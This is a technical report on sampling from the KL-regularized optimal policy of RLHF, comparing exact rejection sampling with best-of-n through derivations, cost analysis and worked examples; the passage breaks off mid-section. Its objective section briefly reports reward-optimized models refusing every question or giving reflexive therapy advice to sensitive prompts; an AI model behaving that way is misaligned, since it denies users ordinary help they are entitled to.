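# Exact rejection sampling from the KL-regularized optimal policy compared with best-of-n

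## The reward-tilted target and the two samplers

Rejection sampling and best-of-n are two methods for getting better output from a language model without retraining it. Both draw responses from the model and choose among them using scores from a second model. Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n draws. Rejection sampling accepts each draw with a probability that rises with its score. The output of exact rejection sampling follows the probability distribution that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chat models on people's preferences, is designed to reach.

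The draws come from the reference model, π0. This is usually a pretrained model fine-tuned on example answers, so many papers call it the SFT (supervised fine-tuning) policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over responses, and π0(y|x) is the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with response y.

The scores r(x, y) come from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses to the same prompt people prefer. In the usual set-up, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second, so a response that scores 1 higher is preferred about 73% of the time.

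### The objective and its solution

A policy that only maximized the reward would put all its probability on the top-scoring response. That is a poor aim when the score is only a stand-in for what people want. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward for safety, whose maximizer tends to refuse every question. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) reports a milder version of this problem. Many of Anthropic's earlier models gave the same exaggerated reply, such as advice to seek therapy, to anything remotely sensitive, which the paper blames on over-optimization for harmlessness.

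The standard remedy is to charge the policy for departing from the reference model. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average over responses drawn from the new policy π:

```
KL(π‖π0) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) ) ]
```

It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere, and it grows as π favours responses that π0 seldom produces. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain why developers want it small: a small divergence implies that the abilities of the reference model largely survive. KL-regularized reinforcement learning therefore looks for the policy that maximizes

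```
E_{y∼π} [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π0)
```

The temperature β is the price of a unit of divergence. (Language models have another "temperature", which flattens or sharpens the probabilities of the next word. The two are unrelated settings.)

This problem has a closed-form solution. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, works through the algebra, which is short once one leaves the prompt x out of the notation. Define

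```
Z  = Σ_y π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)
π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z
```

The products π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing by their sum Z, the normalizer, makes them so. Now rewrite the objective:

```
E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π0)
   = −β · E_π[ log( π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]
   = β·log Z − β · E_π[ log( π(y) / π*(y) ) ]
   = β·log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)
```

The first term does not depend on π. The second is a KL divergence, which by Gibbs' inequality is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is the tilted policy π*, obtained by multiplying each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and then rescaling. The last line also shows that any other policy π falls short of this optimum by exactly β·KL(π‖π*).

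Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The table gives each response's reward and its probability under the reference model, under the tilted policy at three temperatures, and, in the last column, under best-of-n with n = 3.

| Response | Reward | Reference model | Tilted, β = 10 | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 | Best-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 57% | 28% | under 1% | 22% |
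| B | 1 | 30% | 31% | 38% | 5% | 51% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 12% | 34% | 95% | 27% |

At β = 10 the tilted policy is close to the reference model, and at β = 0.25 it returns C nearly every time. As β grows without limit, the tilted policy approaches the reference model, and as β approaches zero, all the probability concentrates on the response with the highest reward. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tie β to trust in the reward model, recommending a small value if the model is accurate and robust and a larger one otherwise.

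A value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, gives β = 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, with rewards first rescaled to a standard spread. At β = 0.01, an advantage of one unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability in the tilted policy by e^100, or roughly 10^43. Meta trained for between 200 and 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the resulting models may not have come close to the formula's optimum. Exact sampling draws from the policy that RLHF aims at, which can differ considerably from the one that training produces.

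### Why the formula does not give a sampler

The formula for π* is explicit, but Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every response the model could give. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the words and word fragments from which a model builds text), there are about 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens, and the reward model would have to score each one.

Nor does generating one token at a time avoid the sum. A language model writes by drawing the first token, then the second given the first, and so on. The tilted policy has next-token probabilities too, and one can write them down:

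```
π*(token | x, prefix) = π0(token | x, prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)
```

Here V(prefix) is the average of exp(r/β) over all the reference model's possible completions of that prefix, so V of the empty prefix is Z(x). Each step therefore requires an average over all possible completions, but an ordinary reward model scores only finished responses. A promising opening may lead mostly to bad endings, and neither the reference model's next-token probabilities nor the reward model's scores show this in advance.

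One quantity is easy to compute. For two given responses y and y′, Z(x) cancels from the ratio of their tilted probabilities:

```
π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x) = π0(y|x) / π0(y′|x) · exp( (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / β )
```

So given two finished responses, we can compute exactly how much more often the first should appear than the second. Rejection sampling draws finished responses from π0, which accounts for the first factor, then randomly accepts each one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). It therefore samples from the target without computing Z(x). Reinforcement learning also avoids computing Z(x), but it does so by adjusting a network's weights until its ordinary token-by-token output approximates π*.

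### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n responses independently from the reference model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't use β or Z(x), and its only randomness comes from the draws.

Best-of-n works well in practice. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, and compared ways of improving the answers with a reward model. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest model to a single answer from that model 68% of the time, compared with only 58% for reinforcement learning against the same kind of reward model. The comparison somewhat favors best-of-n, which uses 64 times as much computation on each question. Nakano and colleagues also point out that a model with many attempts can visit many more websites and judge what it found with hindsight.

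If no two distinct responses have the same score, best-of-n returns response y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n. Here F(y) is the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores lower. For response B in the table, where n = 3, this is 0.9³ − 0.6³, or 51%.

This expression depends only on the order of the rewards. Doubling or cubing every reward leaves best-of-n unchanged but changes the tilted policy, which depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. The two methods therefore describe different families of distributions. In the example, rewards rise in equal steps from A to B to C, so any tilted policy multiplies the odds by the same factor at each step. Best-of-3 multiplies the odds of B against A by 4.75 but the odds of C against B by only about 1.6, which no value of β can reproduce. The families share their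 endpoints. Best-of-n equals the reference model at n = 1, and as n grows without limit it concentrates on the top-scoring response, as the tilted policy does when β approaches 0.

How far does best-of-n move from the reference model? The usual answer is the formula

```
KL(best-of-n ‖ π0) ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n
```

with natural logarithms. For n = 4 the right-hand side is about 0.64, for n = 16 about 1.84 and for n = 64 about 3.17, so each doubling of n adds at most a little under 0.7 once n is large. Many papers state the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is wrong and that the expression is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n becomes, best-of-n can do no more than return the good output every time, which puts the true divergence at log 2, about 0.69, while the formula climbs for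 ever.

The error is harmless in many applications. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no single response has probability above δ under the reference model, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005. Long free-form answers will often meet such a condition, but answers to yes-or-no questions and arithmetic problems will not. For these, a plot of reward against the formula makes it look as if best-of-n diverges further from the reference model than it does.

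### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Papers on language models often use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n, which is a different method, so readers can easily confuse the two. Nakano and colleagues describe their method under the heading "Rejection sampling (best-of-n)". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses "rejection sampling" for models that draw a batch of responses, most often 16, and use a preference model to choose one. *Llama 2* uses the term for taking the best of K outputs, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) does the same, with K typically between 10 and 30.

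Statisticians use the term "rejection sampling" differently. Xiong and colleagues warn about the two usages and trace the original method to a 1951 paper by John von Neumann. The method produces samples from a target distribution that is hard to sample from directly, using draws from an easier distribution called the proposal. Each draw is accepted at random, with a probability that depends on how likely it is under the target relative to the proposal. The accepted draws follow the target distribution.

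Best-of-n discards responses, so calling it "rejection sampling" has some basis. But it discards a response when another in the batch scores higher, whereas von Neumann's test judges each response separately and sometimes accepts a mediocre one. Best-of-n also fixes the number of draws beforehand, while von Neumann's method keeps drawing until a response passes. Liu and colleagues, who use von Neumann's method to build training data, connect the two by letting β go to zero, in which case the test rejects every candidate except the highest-scoring one.

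Lambert uses "rejection sampling" to mean selecting the top-scoring responses and then fine-tuning on them, and "best-of-N" to mean the same selection without fine-tuning. In the two *Llama* reports, the selected responses are also used for training. Here "rejection sampling" has its statistical sense, and picking the top-scoring response is always called best-of-n.

### Measuring the distance from the target

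To compare samplers with the target one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions lie. KL divergence is one. A second, total variation distance, is easier to interpret: it is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to any one event. Equivalently,

```
TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ_y | P(y) − Q(y) |
```

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no response in common. A distance of 0.01 from the tilted policy is a strong guarantee, because the frequency of any property of a response, such as being rude, exceeding a given length or containing a factual error, then differs from its frequency under the tilted policy by at most one percentage point.

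In the three-response example, the total variation distance between best-of-3 and the tilted policy with β = 1 is about 0.13, which is the difference in the probability they assign to response B. They are still close as measured by the objective. Best-of-3 has an average reward of 1.055 and a divergence of 0.325 from the reference model, compared with 1.064 and 0.297 for the tilted policy. The tilted policy is slightly better on both measures, as the derivation implies some tilted policy should be, but best-of-3 needs only three draws and no knowledge of how large the rewards can be.

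A toy example with three responses can't settle anything about real models, where the spread of rewards and the reward model's errors both matter, but it does show why the choice between the methods is not obvious. Rejection sampling can draw exactly from the optimal policy of the KL-regularized objective, but it needs an unpredictable and possibly enormous number of draws. Best-of-n does not reach that optimum, though its number of draws is fixed in advance. The remaining questions are what exactness gains over best-of-n and how many draws that gain justifies.

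## The acceptance test and its expected cost

Exact rejection sampling needs one thing that best-of-n does not: a reward bound B, a number that no response's reward exceeds. If a program checks answers and gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, B = 1 will do. Many reward models have no obvious ceiling, and finding a usable bound for them is a problem of its own, so assume for now that B is known. For a prompt x and a temperature β, the sampler runs a short loop:

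```
repeat
    draw a response y from π0(·|x) and compute r(x, y)
    draw u uniformly from [0, 1]
until u < exp( (r(x, y) − B) / β )
return y
```

The exponential is the probability that y passes the test, and it lies between 0 and 1 because the reward never exceeds B. A response with reward B always passes. One that scores β below B passes 37% of the time, and one that scores 5β below B passes less than 1%.

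Taking logarithms of both sides turns the test into r(x, y) > B + β·log u. Each response is therefore accepted if its reward exceeds a newly drawn random threshold, which is β below B on average. When the temperature β is low, the threshold is nearly always close to B. Only the gap between a response's reward and B matters, so adding 10 to every reward and to B doesn't change the test.

In the example with three responses, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, so the reward bound is 2. The table shows the expected counts when the test is applied to 1,000 draws at β = 1.

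| Response | Drawn | Chance of passing | Accepted | Share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 13.5% | 81 | 28% |
| B | 300 | 36.8% | 110 | 38% |
| C | 100 | 100% | 100 | 34% |

The last column matches the tilted policy at β = 1. The sampler discards about 71% of the draws to get it.

### Why accepted responses follow the tilted policy

The proof takes two lines, again leaving the prompt out of the notation. The chance that a single draw turns out to be y and also passes the test is

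```
π0(y) · exp( (r(y) − B)/β ) = exp(−B/β) · π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)
                            = exp(−B/β) · Z · π*(y)
```

The second line uses the definition of π*. The factor exp(−B/β)·Z is the same for every response, so responses get drawn and accepted in proportion to π*. Because π* sums to one, adding up over all responses gives the overall acceptance rate:

```
a = Z · exp(−B/β)
```

Dividing the first expression by a gives P(y | accepted) = π*(y). After a rejection the loop starts again, so the response it returns follows π* exactly, whichever round produces it.

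Z appears in the proof but not in the loop. The textbook version of the method, which Xiong and colleagues describe, accepts a draw with probability π*(y)/(M·π0(y)), where M is the density-ratio bound, the largest value of π*(y)/π0(y) over all responses. That looks unusable here, because π* contains the unknown Z. But M contains it too. The ratio π*(y)/π0(y) equals exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is largest for the response with the highest reward. If B is tight, meaning that some response actually attains it, then

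```
M = exp(B/β) / Z

π*(y) / (M·π0(y)) = [ exp(r(y)/β)/Z ] / [ exp(B/β)/Z ]
                  = exp( (r(y) − B)/β )
```

Liu and colleagues use this cancellation to derive their sampler. The reference model's probabilities also cancel, so the sampler never needs the value of π0(y|x) and works even with a model whose provider returns only text.

The proof requires that no response score above B. If one did, its computed acceptance probability would exceed 1. The sampler could only accept it every time, so it would appear less often than it should under π*.

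### How many draws it takes

Z is needed to predict the cost. Each draw passes with probability a, independently of the others, so the number of draws N has a geometric distribution, like the number of rolls of a die until the first six:

```
P(N = k) = (1 − a)^(k−1) · a
E[N]     = 1/a = exp(B/β) / Z
```

Consider a task, such as a programming problem with tests, where a response earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose 5% of the reference model's responses pass, β = 0.5, and B = 1. The sampler always accepts a passing response and accepts a failing one with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%. Out of 1,000 draws, it accepts all 50 passing responses and about 129 of the 950 failing ones. The acceptance rate is therefore 0.179, the mean number of draws is 5.6, and 50/179, or 28%, of accepted responses pass. Calculating the acceptance rate from the normalizer gives the same result: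 Z = 0.95 + 0.05·exp(2) = 1.319, and 1.319·exp(−2) = 0.179.

The number of draws varies widely around its mean of 5.6. The sampler stops at the first draw 18% of the time but needs more than 10 draws 14% of the time. A 95% chance of getting an accepted response requires allowing up to 16 draws, and a 99% chance requires 24. When the acceptance rate is low, these two limits are about 3 and 4.6 times the mean. Past rejections do not change the expected number of further draws, which is still 5.6 even after 20 rejections in a row.

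The chance that the sampler stops at draw k and returns y is (1 − a)^(k−1)·a·π*(y), which splits into one factor for k and another for y. A response accepted on the hundredth draw therefore has the same distribution as one accepted on the first, and is no better on average.

The draws can run in parallel. In the pass/fail example, a batch of 16 contains at least one accepted response 96% of the time. If it contains several, the sampler can return the first or pick one at random, and the output still follows π*. If it returned the highest-scoring one, the output would no longer follow π*, because the sampler would be selecting on reward a second time.

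Acceptance rates also differ from prompt to prompt, and the average rate can be a misleading guide to the number of draws needed. Suppose half of the prompts have an acceptance rate of 50% and the other half 0.1%. The average rate is about 25%, which suggests four draws per prompt. The true average is 501, because each of the hard prompts needs an average of 1,000 draws.

### Why the cost exceeds what the KL divergence suggests

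With a tight reward bound, the mean number of draws exp(B/β)/Z is exactly M. The logarithm of M has a name of its own, the Rényi divergence of infinite order, written D∞:

```
D∞(π*‖π0) = max_y log( π*(y)/π0(y) ) = log M
```

KL(π*‖π0) is the average of the log-ratio log(π*/π0) under π*, and log M is the maximum of the same log-ratio, so log M is at least KL(π*‖π0). The mean number of draws is therefore at least exp(KL). A tilted policy with a KL divergence of 5 from the reference model needs at least 148 draws per response on average, and one with a divergence of 10 needs at least 22,000.

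These figures are floors, and the true cost can be far higher. For the tilted policy, the difference between the two divergences has a simple form. Since log(π*(y)/π0(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z, subtracting the average from the maximum gives

```
log M − KL(π*‖π0) = ( B − E_{π*}[r] ) / β
```

The log of the expected number of draws exceeds the KL divergence by the highest possible reward minus the tilted policy's average reward, divided by β. In the pass/fail example, the tilted policy's average reward is 0.28, so the difference is 0.72/0.5 = 1.44. The KL divergence is also 0.28, so exp(KL) is only 1.3, while the sampler needs 5.6 draws on average.

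The difference is larger still when a few very rare responses score far above the rest. Suppose that the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cut off at 5. At β = 1, the tilted policy is almost exactly the same bell curve moved up by one standard deviation. The KL divergence is only 0.5, but the mean number of draws is exp(4.5), about 90. If the cutoff were 6, the mean number of draws would rise to about 245, although the target distribution would hardly change. The acceptance probabilities are scaled to the maximum reward, so the sampler rejects nearly all responses even though it will almost never draw one near that maximum.

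Xiong and colleagues give a more general reason to expect low acceptance rates, which is that the density ratio in high-dimensional problems often grows exponentially with the dimension. A response of several hundred tokens is high-dimensional, but length alone does not lower the acceptance rate here. The ratio π*(y)/π0(y) depends on y only through its reward, so M never exceeds exp(range/β), where the range is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. If the scores of long answers stay within the same range as those of short ones, this bound is the same for both. The exponential growth does occur when a reward adds up over tokens. If the best choice at each of 200 tokens raised the ratio by a factor of 1.05, M would be about 17,000.

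### No exact sampler needs fewer draws on average

Rejection sampling needs no more draws on average than any other procedure that produces the same distribution, even though it tests each response separately and makes no use of those it has rejected. Comparing responses or adjusting the acceptance standard along the way cannot lower the average.

Take any procedure that draws responses one at a time from the reference model, decides after each draw whether to stop, and then returns one of the responses drawn so far. Let N be the number of draws it makes, and suppose that its output follows π* exactly. It can return a particular response y only if y turned up at least once. Therefore

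```
π*(y) = P(output = y)
      ≤ E[ number of times y turns up ]
      = E[N] · π0(y)
```

The last step is Wald's identity, which needs an argument because N depends on the draws. Whether the procedure makes a kth draw depends on the first k − 1 draws and perhaps on some coin tosses, but not on the kth draw. So if there is a kth draw, it equals y with probability π0(y), and the probability that the procedure makes a kth draw and gets y is π0(y)P(N ≥ k). Summing over k gives π0(y)E[N], because the sum of P(N ≥ k) is E[N].

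Dividing by π0(y) gives E[N] ≥ π*(y)/π0(y). This holds for every response, including the one with the largest ratio, so E[N] ≥ M. Rejection sampling with a tight reward bound uses M draws on average, so it is optimal by this measure. The argument applies even to a procedure given Z and every response's reward in advance, which would still need at least M draws on average.

The underlying question in probability theory is how to choose a stopping time for a sequence of independent draws so that the final draw has exactly a prescribed distribution. Letac (1975) studied this question in *On Building Random Variables of a Given Distribution*. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove the bound for data compression, where a sender and a receiver share a long list of random draws and the sender transmits the position of one draw, chosen so that the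 draw follows a target distribution. Their main theorem covers samplers that return the last draw they examine, and an appendix extends it to samplers that may return an earlier one.

They also cite a result of Agustsson and Theis that covers a wider class of algorithms. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory (RP ≠ NP), the expected running time of any general-purpose algorithm for this compression task must grow at least exponentially with the KL divergence. Goc and Flamich's bound is stronger, since D∞ is never below KL, but it applies to fewer algorithms.

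The theorem limits only the mean number of draws, not the rest of the distribution, as greedy rejection sampling shows. According to *Rejection-Sampled Linear Codes for Lossy Compression and Channel Simulation* (2025), Harsha and colleagues proposed this method to make the acceptance probability as large as possible at each step. In the pass/fail example at β = 0.5, the output should fail 72% of the time, and 95% of draws fail. The greedy sampler accepts a failing first draw with probability 0.72/0.95, or 76%, and always accepts a passing one, so it stops after a single draw 77% of the time. Failures accepted on the first draw already account for the required 72% of outputs, so in the other 23% of cases the sampler has to keep drawing until a response passes, which takes 20 more draws on average. The mean is 1 + 0.23·20 = 5.6 draws, the same as for ordinary rejection sampling.

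The greedy method finishes after one draw three times out of four, but it needs the actual value of π*(y)/π0(y), and therefore Z. Ordinary rejection sampling has the same mean number of draws and doesn't require Z.

A procedure that always makes n draws from the reference model returns y with probability at most n·π0(y). So if n is smaller than M, no rule for choosing among the n responses, including best-of-n, reproduces π*. To use fewer than M draws, a method must accept some error, draw from something other than the reference model, or reject responses before they are complete.

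### What happens at low temperatures

Papers often give exp(range/β) as the number of draws rejection sampling needs. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) consider generators that produce their output in T steps, and apply the acceptance test at every step. If rewards are known only to lie between −B and B, their guarantee, in this report's notation, is at most T·exp(2B/β) draws in total. They conclude that rejection sampling is computationally infeasible for strong alignment, meaning a small β.

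That conclusion is too pessimistic for many tasks. The next table shows the pass/fail example at several temperatures, with the reference model's pass rate still at 5%. The rewards have a range of 1, so the worst case is exp(1/β).

| β | Acceptance rate | Mean draws | Pass rate of output | exp(1/β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.399 | 2.5 | 12.5% | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.179 | 5.6 | 28% | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.067 | 14.8 | 74% | 55 |
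| 0.1 | 0.050 | 20.0 | 99.9% | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 20.0 | nearly 100% | 485 million |

At β = 0.1, the worst-case formula overstates the expected number of draws by a factor of about 1,100. The sampler almost never accepts a failing response, so it keeps drawing until one passes, which takes 1/0.05 = 20 draws on average. Lowering β further cannot raise the average above 20.

For a pass rate p, the acceptance rate is p + (1 − p)·exp(−1/β). The mean number of draws is therefore at most the smaller of 1/p and exp(1/β), and at least half of it. So exp(1/β) is a good estimate of the mean only when passing responses are rarer than exp(−1/β).

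Suppose one response in a million from the reference model passes. At β = 0.1 the mean number of draws is about 21,600, close to the worst case, and the output still fails 98% of the time. The tilted policy at that temperature multiplies the odds of passing by 22,026, but odds of one in a million are too low for that to make a pass likely. At β = 0.05 the output almost always passes, but finding it takes about 998,000 draws on average because the reference model so rarely produces a passing response.

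Rewards with more than two values obey a similar rule. Choose any gap g and consider the responses that score within g of B. Each passes the test with probability at least exp(−g/β), so the acceptance rate is at least exp(−g/β) times the chance of drawing one of them. The mean number of draws is then at most

```
exp(g/β) / P_{y∼π0}( r(y) ≥ B − g )
```

Setting g to the full range of the rewards gives a bound of exp(range/β), and setting it to zero gives a bound of one over the probability of drawing a top-scoring response. An intermediate value often gives a much better bound than either. For the bell curve cut off at 5, with β = 1, setting g to 4.5 gives a bound of about 290 draws, while the true mean is 90.

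So the number of draws needed at low temperatures depends on how often the reference model comes close to the highest achievable reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean number of draws is roughly 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. With the bell curve, the sampler would need roughly 64 million draws at β = 0.01, the value Meta used for the smaller *Llama 2* models, because it would accept almost nothing but responses within a few hundredths of the cutoff. These figures assume that the bound B equals the highest achievable reward. If B exceeds it by some margin, the mean number of draws is multiplied by exp(margin/β), which grows without limit as β falls.

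## When the largest reward is unknown

The acceptance test compares every reward with B, the largest reward, but developers seldom know B for a learned reward model. Liu and colleagues use a ranking model to estimate the probability p that a response beats a baseline response to the same prompt, and they define the reward as log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper bound. A response that beats the baseline 99% of the time scores 4.6, one that beats it 99.9% of the time scores 6.9, and each additional nine adds another 2.3. At β = 0.5, their usual setting, raising B by 2.3 to allow for one more nine makes the sampler about 100 times slower.

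A bound that holds for one prompt may also fail for another. Liu and colleagues pick the baseline at random from the reference model's responses, so an unusually poor baseline raises every score for that prompt. Other reward models trained on comparisons have a similar problem, because the training data constrain only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, not the overall level.

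Even when the reward has a known upper bound, the largest reward the reference model can reach may be lower. Suppose a program scores answers 1 or 0, and the reference model cannot solve a particular problem. Every response scores 0, so the tilted policy is the same as the reference model, and a single draw would be an exact sample. A sampler with B = 1 still accepts each response with probability only exp(−1/β), so at β = 0.1 it makes 22,026 draws on average.

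### Bounds that are too high or too low

A bound that is too high by d multiplies every acceptance probability by the same factor, exp(−d/β), so accepted responses still follow the tilted policy exactly. The only drawback is that each accepted response takes exp(d/β) times as many samples on average. In the problem that the model cannot solve, d is 1.

A bound b that is too low changes the output, because the acceptance probability stops at 1 for every response that scores above b. This is clipping, and one line of algebra gives its effect:

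```
min( 1, exp((r(y) − b)/β) ) = exp( (min(r(y), b) − b)/β )

P(y | accepted) = π0(y) · exp( min(r(y), b)/β ) / Z_b
```

Z_b is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The second line is the tilted policy with min(r, b) in place of r, so the clipped sampler draws exactly from the tilted policy for a reward capped at b. Responses that score below b keep the right frequencies relative to one another. Those above b appear in the same proportions as under the reference model, because the clipped reward is b for all of them.

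In the example with responses A, B and C, the correct bound is 2. If b is set to 1 instead, with β = 1, the sampler accepts 37% of the A's and all of the B's and C's. The output is then 36% A, 48% B and 16% C, where the tilted policy would give 28%, 38% and 34%. The ratio of B to A is still correct, but C loses more than half of its share. The acceptance rate rises from 29% to 62%, so the error looks like an improvement to anyone who tracks only the number of draws per accepted sample. A draw that scores above b proves that b is too low, but not seeing one is only weak evidence that b is high enough.

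How large can the error be? Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, studied clipped rejection sampling for language models. They prove that its total variation distance from the target is at most the probability that the target gives to responses above the bound. This overstates the damage, because clipping removes only part of the probability of those responses. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026), in *Uniform Race*, use a tighter limit that counts only the excess:

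```
m = exp(b/β) / Z

TV ≤ E_{y∼π0} [ max( π*(y)/π0(y) − m, 0 ) ]
```

Here m is the density ratio of a response that scores exactly b. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) builds its analysis on the same quantity, which it describes as the mass of the target lost by truncating the density ratio.

### A bell curve with no upper end

If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so at least one has the largest reward. Such a response may be so rare that a reward distribution with no maximum is a better description. Suppose rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 2β. Under the tilted policy, rewards follow the same distribution shifted up by σ²/β, which is 2σ. No finite B is an upper bound on these rewards, so any choice of B clips the acceptance probabilities of some responses.

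Let the bound be c standard deviations above the mean, and let Φ(c) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below c. The acceptance rate is

```
a = exp(2 − 2c) · Φ(c − 2)  +  1 − Φ(c)
```

The first term comes from responses below the bound and the second from those above it, all of which pass.

| Bound | Mean draws | Total variation distance | Average reward of output | Draws that exceed the bound |
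|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 11 | 0.27 | 1.50σ | 1 in 44 |
| 3σ | 60 | 0.079 | 1.84σ | 1 in 741 |
| 4σ | 407 | 0.0098 | 1.97σ | 1 in 31,574 |
| 5σ | 2,982 | 0.0005 | 2.00σ | 1 in 3.5 million |

The target's average reward is 2σ. A bound of 3σ comes fairly close to the target with 60 draws, and a bound of 4σ reduces the distance from the target by a factor of eight but takes about seven times as many draws. For the 3σ bound, the true distance is 0.079, while the upper limit from Eikema and colleagues is 0.159 and the tighter limit is 0.085.

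Two distributions can have a small total variation distance and still give rare events very different probabilities. Under the tilted policy, 2.3% of responses score above 4σ. With the bound at 3σ, only 0.19% do, about a twelfth of the correct share. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the reward model scores these responses accurately, but the 3σ bound is a poor choice for someone who wants the exact tilted policy in order to see them.

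Sampling can be efficient even when the density ratio has no finite bound. Eikema and colleagues give an example with Poisson distributions, which describe counts of random events. They draw counts from a distribution with a mean of 10 to approximate one with a mean of 11. The density ratio grows by 10% each time the count rises by one, so it has no maximum, yet the clipped sampler gets within 0.0001 of the target while accepting one draw in four. The two distributions are so close that counts with large ratios are rare, and clipping those ratios causes little error.

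Their experiments with language models also suggest that a fairly crude bound can be good enough for some purposes. One experiment used GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. The target distribution stayed as close as possible to this model while containing only biographies of scientists, half of them women. The draws came from a second model already trained towards this target, which produced 69% scientists and 27% women. With a bound that gave an acceptance rate of one in ten, they estimated 99.7% scientists and 44.8% women. At one in a thousand, the figures were 99.8% and 49.5%. At the higher acceptance rate, the estimated total variation distance from the target was still 0.27, even though the proportions of scientists and women were nearly right.

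### Giving the reward a ceiling

The simplest way to get a valid B is to use a reward that cannot exceed 1. With the ranking model of Liu and colleagues, a developer could use the probability p as the reward instead of log(p/(1 − p)), and set B = 1. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it would return the same responses, but the tilted policy would change a great deal.

If one response beats the baseline 99% of the time and another 99.9%, the tilted policy with the original reward and β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the second against the first by about 100. With p as the reward, the gap between them is only 0.009, and the factor drops to 1.02. Lowering the temperature β to about 0.002 would restore the factor of 100, but it would also multiply the odds of a 60% response against a 50% response by more than 10²⁰, compared with about 2 under the original target.

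Rewarding p may be better, since the difference between 99% and 99.9% could easily be noise in the ranking model. But this changes the objective, so the developer should do it because they think p is a better reward, not because it makes sampling convenient. Capping the reward at some level b is a milder change, since it preserves all differences below b. By the algebra above, capping gives exactly the same output as running the sampler with b as a bound that is too low.

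### Setting the bound from pilot draws

Another approach is to draw a batch of pilot responses and set the bound at a high quantile of their rewards. The choice of quantile directly limits the mean number of draws. If one draw in 100 exceeds the bound, the sampler accepts at least one draw in 100, so the mean number of draws is at most 100 for any temperature and reward scale. In the bell-curve example, the mean is 18.

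*Variational Rejection Sampling* (2018) uses this device in training generative models, where the quality of the proposal varies from one training example to another. It sets a separate threshold for each example from a quantile of sampled values, which holds the acceptance rate near a chosen level. For a language model the equivalent would be a separate bound for each prompt. (Madhow and colleagues go further and learn bounds that depend on the partly generated output.)

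Setting the bound at a quantile limits the computation but not the error. With the bound at the 99th percentile, the bell-curve example has a total variation distance of 0.19. A higher bound takes more pilot draws. *Potential Hessian Ascent III* (2026), a paper on simulating a physical model of disordered magnets, gives a rule with a guarantee. The rule sets the bound so that a share 1/(6C) of draws exceed it, where C is a cutoff parameter, and uses a number of pilot draws proportional to C². Under this rule, reducing the share of draws above the bound by a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many pilot draws.

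The pilot can easily take more draws than the sampling. In the bell-curve example, a sampler with its bound at 4σ needs 407 draws on average, but only one draw in 31,574 exceeds 4σ. Without knowing the shape of the curve, one would need tens of thousands of pilot draws to locate that level. That could be reasonable for someone who wanted thousands of responses to a single prompt, since one pilot serves for all of them, but a chatbot that answers each prompt once would need a new pilot for every prompt.

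### The running maximum

Caffo, Booth and Davison (2002), in *Empirical supremum rejection sampling*, do without a separate pilot. Their sampler uses the largest value seen so far as the bound and raises it whenever a draw exceeds it. In terms of rewards:

```
set b to the reward of a first draw
repeat
    draw y from π0(·|x) and u uniformly from [0, 1]
    accept y if u < exp( (r(x, y) − b)/β )
    set b to the larger of b and r(x, y)
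until y was accepted
return y, and keep b for the next response
```

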